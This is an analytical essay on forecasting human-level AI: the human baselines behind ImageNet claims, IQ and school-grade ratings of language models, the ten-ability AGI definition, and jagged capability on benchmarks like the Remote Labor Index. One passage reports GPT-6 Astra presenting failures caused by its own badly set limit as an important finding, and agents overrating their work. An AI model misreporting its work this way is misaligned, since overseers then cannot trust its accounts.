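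Ratings and expected results both describe the machines correctly. A gain of 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, which barely changes the results of a program that almost always loses but greatly changes those of a program that is nearly equal to its opponent. Ratings are more useful for predicting when a machine will catch up, because they show progress long before it starts to win, while expected results are more useful for predicting when the champion will be at risk of losing.

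### Which humans?

The ImageNet challenge was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. People usually put the human error at about 5% and often say that machines passed human level in 2015.

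That human figure comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reported that its better annotator practiced on 500 images, labeled 1,500 more at about one a minute, and got 5.1% of them wrong. That annotator was Karpathy, who had written pessimistically about computer vision in 2012. He says the job required "a lot of learning about dog breeds". A second annotator, who practiced on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong. In nearly half of those mistakes, the annotator had not noticed that the right category was on the list.

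In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the first published result below Karpathy's. The difference is 0.16 percentage points, or two or three images out of 1,500. Russakovsky's group found that about five of those 1,500 images had the wrong official label. With a sample of that size, Karpathy's true error could easily have been between 4.0% and 6.2%. The Microsoft team warned that its result did not mean machines were generally better than people at recognizing objects.

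Using other people as the human standard would have given different dates. AI Impacts asked five acquaintances to try the task without a time limit, and their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%. The next table compares each human standard with the best published machine results.

| Human standard | Error | Year machines reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the five acquaintances | 26% | 2011 |
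| Median of the five | 19% | 2012 |
| Annotator with less practice | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Best of the five | 11% | 2014 |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Either annotator correct | 2.4% | 2016 or 2017 |

The last standard counts an image as correct if at least one of the two annotators got it right, which gives the pair up to ten guesses. It also uses only 204 images, which were easier than average for the best program of 2014. Allowing for the easier images raises the error to about 3.3%, which is why the date is uncertain. So programs reached "human level" on one test, with one way of scoring, anywhere between 2011 and 2017, depending on the standard.

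In medicine, whether a program has reached human level can depend on which doctors it is compared with. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* reports that one program for diagnosing diabetic eye disease was significantly more accurate than general ophthalmologists working without it, but about as accurate as retina specialists. The program could therefore reasonably count as better than the doctors at a clinic without a retina specialist, but not those at a specialist eye hospital.

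A human baseline can still support a good forecast if the forecaster knows whose performance it measures. Russakovsky and colleagues knew how much practice their annotators had needed, and predicted that people would soon need "significant effort, expertise, and time" to beat the best programs. The Microsoft result confirmed their prediction within months.

### Which forecasts fail?

A chess program played as well as an average tournament player in 1966, but programs took another 40 years to surpass the best human. A forecaster who expected programming to take as long after AlphaCode matched the median competitive programmer in February 2022 would have predicted victory over the best programmers in 2062, more than 36 years too late. A forecaster who expected machines to surpass the best humans almost at once would have been wrong by 40 years in chess but by less than four in programming.

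In every case where the record covers most of the human range, machines took at least two or three years to cross it. Go seems to be an exception only if one counts from AlphaGo's first victory over a professional, five months before it beat Lee Sedol. Other programs had spent decades approaching that level. Forecasts that machines would stay near human level for a long time did well for board games but have done badly for programming and competition mathematics since 2022.

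The recorded crossings are also not a fair sample of all tasks. Most are games, contests or tests with clear scores, and nearly all are complete. A task on which machines are still within the human range after 30 years has no crossing time yet, so it is missing from the table. Leaving out such tasks makes the average crossing time too short. Future crossings may be shorter, however. AI Impacts warns that past crossings are a weaker guide if future progress comes from a different source, such as AI systems improving themselves.

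## Can an IQ score or a school grade describe an AI system?

The human range covers one task at a time, whereas people use an IQ score or a school grade to sum up how well someone does across many tasks. Since 2023 they have also applied both to AI systems, describing a chatbot as having an IQ of 136 or being at the level of a high-schooler. A forecaster who extends a series of such ratings can name a year when machines will reach the level of a genius or a researcher.

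### What an IQ score means

An IQ score is a rank within a human population. Test makers give the same questions to a large sample of people and convert the results to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores 130 or more. The scale has no unit of intelligence comparable to a centimeter of length.

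A rank on a set of puzzles is useful because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as Charles Spearman observed in 1904. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single statistical dimension, called a common factor, explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across many tests. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, people who score 140 on one will average 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 120 on the other. The common factor also predicts education, job performance and health.

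Psychologists disagree about whether a single mental capacity causes these correlations. Some think instead that the tests draw on overlapping skills, or that skills help one another develop. The prediction works for people either way, but it depends on correlations found in people, which an AI system may not share.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain it with a standard model of test answers. If ξ is the trait that the test is meant to measure, a person's score on question i is

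X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i,

where λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, α_i is the part of the score that does not depend on it, and ε_i is random error. The test is invariant if two test-takers with the same ξ have the same chance of every possible score, whichever group they belong to. A reasoning test in English fails this condition for native speakers and new learners. A learner who reasons just as well will misread some questions and score lower.

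Each part of the formula can differ for a language model. A model that saw a question in training may answer it correctly with little of the ability being tested, which raises α_i. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, warn that this is likely with psychological tests, which are short and often available online. The errors also differ, because people lose points when they get tired or run out of time, while a model's answer can change when someone reorders the options. λ_i can change as well. For example, repeating a list of digits strains a person's memory, but a language model still has the list in its input.

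Researchers have found large failures of invariance in questionnaires. Many questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires and similar instruments. Scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but at +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The models tended to agree or disagree regardless of content, and this tendency accounted for 81–90% of the variation in their answers, compared with 9–16% in people's. It matters less on IQ tests, where questions have right answers, so these results cannot show how badly an IQ test fails.

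Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build new ones for AI. This conclusion is stronger than their argument requires. If a job consists of answering questions like those on an exam, the exam score is good evidence of how well an AI system can do it, even if the test measures something different in machines than in people. But without invariance, forecasters can't infer from the score that the system can do everything else a person with that score could do.

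### IQ scores for language models

Machines could do well on IQ tests long before language models. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average of 100 on some of them. It recognized a few common types of question and could do nothing else.

In March 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen reported in *Scientific American* that ChatGPT had a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.9% of the people in the test's American sample. *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* (2023), by another clinician trained in cognitive testing, objected that the test's assumptions about working memory and earlier exposure to the questions do not hold for AI.

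The website TrackingAI regularly gives models an online test from Mensa Norway and a test of its own that it keeps offline. The Mensa questions are visual patterns, which the site describes in words for models that take only text. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) shows that the ten highest scores all came from text-only tests and that models working from images ranked lower. Another site, AI IQ, estimates IQs from AI benchmarks instead of an IQ test. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, its founder, Ryan Shea, converts each model's scores on 12 benchmarks to IQs with "hand-calibrated difficulty curves" and averages the results. Most people have never tried these benchmarks, so the conversion depends on Shea's judgment of how someone with a given IQ would do.

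The same model can score very differently on different IQ tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa Norway test and 116 on an offline test, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*.

| Model | Scale | Score | People who score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Mensa Norway | 136 | 1 in 120 |
| o3 | TrackingAI's offline test | 116 | 1 in 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mensa Norway | 141 | 1 in 320 |
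| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AI IQ | 131 | 1 in 50 |

o3's 20-point gap could come from training on the public questions or from the offline test being harder. Scores for models available in 2023 differ even more. AI IQ puts GPT-4 Turbo at about 75, but Roivainen had given 155 to a weaker model several months before GPT-4 Turbo came out.

### Two systems with the same average

AI IQ's total is the average of four parts, so very different systems can get the same total. Here are two made-up ones:

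| | Abstract reasoning | Mathematics | Programming | Academic knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| System B | 95 | 140 | 140 | 105 | 120 |

Systems A and B both score 120, so the score doesn't help anyone choose between them. A software company would do better with System B, but someone who needs help with an unfamiliar puzzle would do better with System A, because B is below the human average at abstract reasoning.

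This matters less for people because few of them would have a profile like System B's. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points. A gap as large as the 45 points between B's programming and abstract reasoning would occur in about one person in 370. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) accepts that IQ scores may reflect a broader set of abilities in humans, but sees no reason to assume this of any other kind of test-taker.

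### Forecasts in school grades

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the future of AI. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. He expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 they could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

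The forecast about college graduates was right for exams and contests, given the olympiad and programming results of 2025. It was less accurate about the other things graduates do at work. In September 2026, the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as effective within a single field under close supervision, but noted that the model did not retain what it learned in a session and that AI models did not adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. The forecast about researchers is not yet due and may well prove about right.

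Aschenbrenner based his date mainly on trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and used school grades to describe what this growth would produce. Extrapolating from the grades alone would have given nearly the same date. A preschooler is about 4 and a high-schooler about 17, so by his comparison models advanced 13 years in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At that pace, they would advance another 11 years, to the level of a 28-year-old researcher, in about 3.4 years, or by mid-2026. The school scale therefore probably added little error to his date.

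A school grade was a worse description of what the models could do. On the ten-part test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 got no points for reasoning about new problems, processing images or storing new memories. A preschooler can describe a picture and remember a new friend's name the next day. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4's abilities were uneven, but attributed most of the gaps to limitations that developers could remove.

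School grades also depend on who assigns them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate. He placed both older models about one stage higher than Aschenbrenner did. By Altman's grades, machines reached a researcher's level two years before Aschenbrenner's date.

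### Forecasts in IQ points

In early 2025 Altman said it felt as if "every year we move one standard deviation of IQ", or 15 points. He added that this was not scientifically accurate and was "just a vibe". The remark described past progress, but listeners could easily extend it to future years.

The best score on AI IQ rose from about 75 in October 2023 to about 135 in early 2026, or about 24 points a year. On the Mensa test, the best score rose only 9 points in about a year, from 136 in April 2025 to 145. But 145 is the highest score the test gives, so the true improvement could be larger. Altman's figure of 15 points a year lies between the two results, and the scales differ too much to judge it more precisely.

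Even an accurate rate would have helped little in predicting particular abilities. In March 2026 the leading models scored above 130 on these IQ scales but failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games (Harvey, *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, 2026). Six months later, GPT-6 Astra did very well on them. At Altman's rate, models would gain 7.5 IQ points in six months, which would not lead anyone to expect such a change.

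An IQ forecast can also exceed the range of human scores. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, only about one person in eight billion would score 195 or higher, so a score above that doesn't correspond to any human rank. A forecast that starts at 136 in May 2026 and adds 15 points a year reaches 195 in about four years. At AI IQ's rate, it takes two and a half years.

### The case for a single number

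The best argument for giving an AI system one score is that AI systems' scores on different tests correlate, as people's do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong common factor across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) repeated the analysis with other benchmarks, and Krakauer repeated it with a small set of well-known models.

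| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All three figures are above the 40–60% typical of people. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average test correlated at 0.81 with the common factor, which implies a correlation of about 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66 between two typical tests. A model one standard deviation above average on one test will therefore tend to be two-thirds of a standard deviation above average on another. This prediction can help someone choose among models, or help a forecaster judge whether progress on one benchmark will extend to similar ones.

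The number of factors is disputed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found three factors, for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. But comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so even this result is compatible with a general factor above all three.

A more serious problem is that the models differ greatly in age. If someone tested children aged 5 to 18 on vocabulary and running, the two scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both. Krakauer warns of the same pattern in models, with old ones bad at everything and new ones good at everything. The models also learn from much of the same text, and companies train them with the popular benchmarks in mind.

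Krakauer tried to reduce the effect of age by analyzing each period separately, using four tests. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024 on, after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. The decline might mean that AI abilities are becoming more specialized, but Krakauer treats it as provisional. The later group contains only four models, so the data can vary in at most three independent directions, and the largest would explain at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common.

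A common factor also cannot show that every model lacks a particular ability. If all the models score zero on a test of long-term memory, their scores do not vary and so cannot correlate with scores on other tests. Researchers would have to leave the test out, and the remaining tests could show a very strong common factor. Scores on that factor would then rank the models well but would not show that all of them are unable to remember a conversation from the day before.

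These studies compare models with one another, so they support a single scale for AI systems but not labeling points on it as the average person or a genius. One defender of such labels, replying to the forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If that happened, a single line would show the overall trend well enough, but it would not predict which abilities come first.

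### The ten-ability test

Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their definition of AGI from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They divided each ability into narrower ones and gave each of those a number of points. Within reasoning about new problems, for example, finding a rule from examples is worth 4 points, deduction 2, understanding what other people believe 2, and planning and adapting to feedback 1 each. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

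| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Processing images | 0 | 4 |
| Processing sound | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

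In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two models. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year, but without newer scores nobody can say how close the latest models are.

The paper acknowledges that its equal weights are a choice. Someone interested in written work might count only the first four abilities, on which GPT-5 earned 36 of 40 points, or 90%. A forecaster using that score would think AGI is much closer than one using the full score of 57%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such formula has an alternative that is about as plausible but gives a very different result.

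*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that adding up the points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that a system could score 90 and still be unable to store a memory, and recommend reporting the whole profile. One stricter formula is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It would hide all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because neither can store memories and both therefore get a zero.

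Critics also object that a list of human abilities is itself an anthropocentric measure of AI. The blog post *a bad definition of agi* notes that the memory tests bar external tools, so a model that saves notes in a file and looks them up the next day gets no credit. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions" and warn that they can mislead people about when AGI will arrive, since they are costly and break down on tasks that take weeks. But the blogger asks why the test then lets GPT-5 write out its reasoning, which also uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. A forecast of what AI will do at work should include the tools people will use with it. Excluding a working method just because people store memories in their heads would be mechanistic chauvinism.

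*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the list leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from the human theory, including smell and touch, so a system could score 100 and still be no help with physical work such as plumbing. The mathematics score is also capped at 10 points, which GPT-5 already has, so a later model that settled famous open problems would earn no extra points for doing so.

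These objections weaken forecasts based on the definition more than the definition itself. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to define human-level AI, and a list of human abilities is a reasonable way to do that. They also state that their score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that psychologists drew up the categories before the dispute about AGI began, so a company cannot quietly drop the abilities its model lacks.

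That advantage depends on people using the list. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to Forrester, Marcus then used a different list of ten requirements, from a bet he had made. Forrester agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived, but used its own definition, which does not mention the ten abilities.

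## Does uneven ability make "human-level" a useless target?

Huang and Marcus could disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI partly because the model's abilities are uneven. It does some things better than almost anyone, but it does other things that may seem easier worse than an ordinary employee. Whether such a system is human-level depends on which tasks one counts, and some researchers have concluded that AGI is the wrong thing to aim at or forecast.

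### The consultant experiment

The word "jagged" comes from a field experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues published in 2023. They recruited 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group and gave about half of them 18 small tasks related to inventing a new shoe, from thinking up ideas to writing marketing copy. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it.

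On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. On the business case, about 84% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it. Dell'Acqua's group called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

The researchers chose the business case because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks were. The experiment also measured consultants using AI, and some of their errors came from trusting a persuasive answer. GPT-4 is now out of date, but people still use the description. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans credits a related phrase, "jagged intelligence", to Karpathy.

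### Theorems and freelance work

By late 2026 the gaps were in different places. AI systems had proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Yet Fable 5.2 completed only 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test to a professional standard. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI said had produced new results on the gaps between prime numbers, completed about 21%.

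The index consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. Part of that rise came from a more favorable setup. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July models worked with a second AI agent that criticized drafts and sent them back for revision, and the best of them had a budget of $150 per project.

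The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models from mid-2026 could finish in minutes some digital art or programming work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly.

A score of 41% also doesn't mean that AI is 41% of the way to doing freelance work, because a project that is nearly good enough counts as a failure. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and scored both the share of requirements met and whether each piece of work was acceptable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met 65% of the requirements for a human employee, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. A forecaster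 could describe the same results as 65% or 0%. Epoch later repeated the test with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them met the standard for employees.

### One system, three dates

To see how uneven ability affects a forecast, suppose a system has the five abilities below, each scored so that a skilled person gets 100, and each score rises at a steady rate. An ability with score s and yearly gain g reaches the human level after (100 − s) / g years.

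| Ability | Score in 2026 | Gain per year | Reaches 100 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90 | 10 | 2027 |
| Writing | 80 | 10 | 2028 |
| Checking its own work | 70 | 6 | 2031 |
| Visual design | 60 | 5 | 2034 |
| Learning on the job | 40 | 4 | 2041 |

The first ability passes human level in 2027, the median one in 2031 and the last in 2041. A forecaster could call any of these the year of human-level AI without being wrong about the system. An employer who wants to fill a job that uses all five abilities needs the 2041 date, and would be ten years early if she used the median.

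Averaging the scores hides the spread, as it did with the ten-part AGI score. The average reaches 100 after about 4.6 years, when three of the five abilities are still below the human mark. The strong common factor that AI scores share does not remove the spread. All five scores here rise in a straight line, so they would correlate perfectly across successive versions of the system, but the first and last abilities would still reach the human mark 14 years apart.

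The last date is also the most sensitive to a single advance. If a new method doubled the yearly gain in learning on the job, from 4 points to 8, that ability would reach 100 in 2033 or 2034, and visual design would be the last to arrive. The final date would come seven years earlier, while the first and the median stayed the same. Mollick made a similar point about real systems in a December 2025 essay. According to Velikov's summary in *The Shape of AI*, Mollick borrowed the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system, and argued that solving it can unlock many capabilities at once. A forecaster who extends the slow trend of the weakest ability can therefore predict a date that is much too late.

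These choices affect what governments do. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun objects to the target itself. In December 2025 he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialized. He argued that people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve. In a 2026 paper, Judah Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues proposed that researchers give up AGI as a goal and aim instead for systems that can learn to outperform people at any important task that people do, and can also take on tasks that people cannot do.

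Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but he thinks the brain's design can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people invented chess and built passenger jets with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

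LeCun answered with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each fiber is either on or off, a simple visual task is a rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible pattern of signals, and the number of such rules is

2^(2^1,000,000).

A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. If 32 binary digits are enough to describe each one, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. The exponent in that number has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of possible rules has more than 300,000, so brains can carry out only an extremely small share of the possible rules.

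The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to any computer anyone could build. Nearly all of those rules are random lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis's argument is similarly weak for forecasting dates, since a cheap laptop can also compute anything computable given unlimited time and memory. LeCun himself said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

His objection counts more against the word "general" than against "human-level". A set of human skills can be narrow from a mathematician's point of view and still be a definite target with a definite date. LeCun has used human-level AI as such a target. In an October 2024 post quoted by Sarma and colleagues, he wrote that reaching it "will take several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer.

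The two men's views suggest different patterns of progress. If abilities are highly specialized, developers should have to work on each one separately, but if learning is general, progress in one ability should spread to others. The Remote Labor Index supports Hassabis's view, because general-purpose models could hardly have gone from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year without improving in many of its 23 fields. But the remaining gaps are evidence that progress does not spread evenly.

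### Are particular human abilities missing?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who helped run the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, argues that AI systems lack people's ability to form abstract concepts and use them in new situations. In 2025 she and her colleagues asked models to solve colored-grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI and state the rule behind each answer. When they presented the grids as text, the best models gave about as many correct answers as people did. But the models' rules captured the intended idea less often than people's rules did, and relied more on superficial patterns.

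*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) gives a longer list of weak or missing abilities, including monitoring one's own thinking, changing approach when something isn't working, learning throughout life, and understanding other people's feelings. The paper attributes these gaps to AI learning mainly from what people write and do, which records little of the mental processes behind it. A finished essay, for example, does not record the moment its author noticed that the first draft was wrong.

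They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practicing checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code for a board with movable pieces, but their most common failure was supplying impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn and Black was already in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake.

Mineault and colleagues also measured a gap that has persisted. Suppose a system has the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task. Its chance of success on a task of t minutes is then e^(−kt), where k is the risk per minute. Dividing the length of task it completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time gives

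ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32,

whatever the value of k. A lower ratio means that the risk falls as the task goes on, as it would for a worker who notices and repairs mistakes. For people the ratio is 0.04. For AI models it has stayed at about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, although the software tasks they complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240.

Models can improve greatly in practice while the ratio stays constant. At a ratio of 0.2, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time also grew 240-fold, from 48 seconds to more than three hours. The human figure may be low partly because it combines people of different skill. People still on course late in a long task are more likely to be experts, so the risk of failure seems to fall even if no individual gets more reliable.

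Other tests from 2026 support the claim that models are bad at checking their own work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work.

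The Center got better results by adding the second agent as a critic. An AI system can have another copy check its draft, so lacking a human ability does not always prevent it from achieving the same result. Mineault and colleagues want to train AI on eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain recordings so that it reproduces more of the human process. This may well help, but forecasters who assume the gaps will last until such data exists are making the error of mechanistic chauvinism. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games without needing brain recordings, after engineers preserved its reasoning between steps.

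### Almost AGI

Mollick, who had helped run the consultant experiment, defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition, or "Jagged AGI". Mollick asked the model to turn a small keyboard into a game console, a task for which he could find no public instructions, and it wrote six working games at the first attempt. It also read the public agendas of 201 local governments and planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his business students had given him the plan. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

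Mollick also asked Fable for a website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint but had detected none of them on its own.

He had already used the same label in April 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could be seen as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). At that time, it often took human expertise to discover where the models worked at all. By November 2026, Mollick thought the gaps were mainly in taste and judgment, and no longer a matter of simple errors or invented facts. When an interviewer for Sana Labs reminded him that models had won gold at mathematics olympiads before ChatGPT could reliably count the r's in "strawberry", he replied that such gaps change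 over time.

A label that fits models 19 months apart, with such different weaknesses, is of little use for dating anything. But Mollick's definition can be checked. It requires "most" experts and "most" tasks, and Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is a little short of most projects. The index has many projects in three-dimensional design, video and audio, and a different mix of computer work could easily put the model above half, so "almost" is a fair description. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) highlights a line in which Mollick wonders "a bit anxiously" how long this phase will last.

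### Every task at expert level

Sarma and colleagues expect that AI may stay jagged instead of becoming uniformly competent. One definition of AGI they review requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all mental tasks, including learning new skills. Uneven progress doesn't make this target ambiguous, because the target depends only on when the last ability reaches that level. In the example with five abilities, that date is 2041, even though programming arrived 14 years earlier.

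Gans's model shows how a system can pass such a test without becoming any less jagged. He compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge, with pylons at the points where the AI knows the answer and planks that sag between them. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters.

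Users therefore meet an AI's weaknesses more often than a simple average suggests. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, and the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long ones. In this model, more training makes the AI better everywhere but leaves it just as uneven. If a span of 3 meters or less counts as human-level, only the short spans qualify at first. After two doublings the spans are 0.5 and 2 meters, so all of them qualify, although the long ones are still four times as long as the short ones.

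A target that covers every task has its own weaknesses. Somebody has to list the tasks and decide how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. A forecast of when AI will meet the target also doesn't describe the years before then, when a system may already far outperform people at most of the tasks.

How much the wording matters depends on how fast AI is improving. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.026 in October 2025 to 0.70 in November 2026, a factor of 27 in about a year. If the odds kept growing at that rate, AI would complete half the projects around the end of 2026, 90% in late summer 2027 and 99% in spring 2028. The thresholds "most projects" and "virtually all projects" would then be only about a year and a half apart. Two scores from different conditions are weak grounds for a forecast, and the last few projects may be unusually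 hard. But when every ability is improving quickly, even a system with very uneven abilities passes the various human-level thresholds within a short time.

### Would people look jagged to a machine?

Calling AI jagged treats human ability as an even baseline. Suppose a machine writes programs ten times as fast as a person but draws floor plans half as fast. If the person's speed on each task is set to 1, the machine's speeds are 10 and 0.5. If the machine's speed is set to 1 instead, the person's speeds are 0.1 and 2. In both cases the larger number is 20 times the smaller. The two spreads are equal for any set of tasks, because inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm. On a machine's scale, people would therefore look exactly as jagged as machines do on ours. For example, people can remember a colleague's preferences for years but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in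 their heads.

Unevenness can also be seen without comparing models to humans, because models differ from one another in where they are strong. Epoch AI rates models on a scale built from AI systems' benchmark results. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the older Fable 5.1's software engineering score of 167. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores is larger than its 4-point overall lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields and likewise found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the best overall but weak at software engineering.

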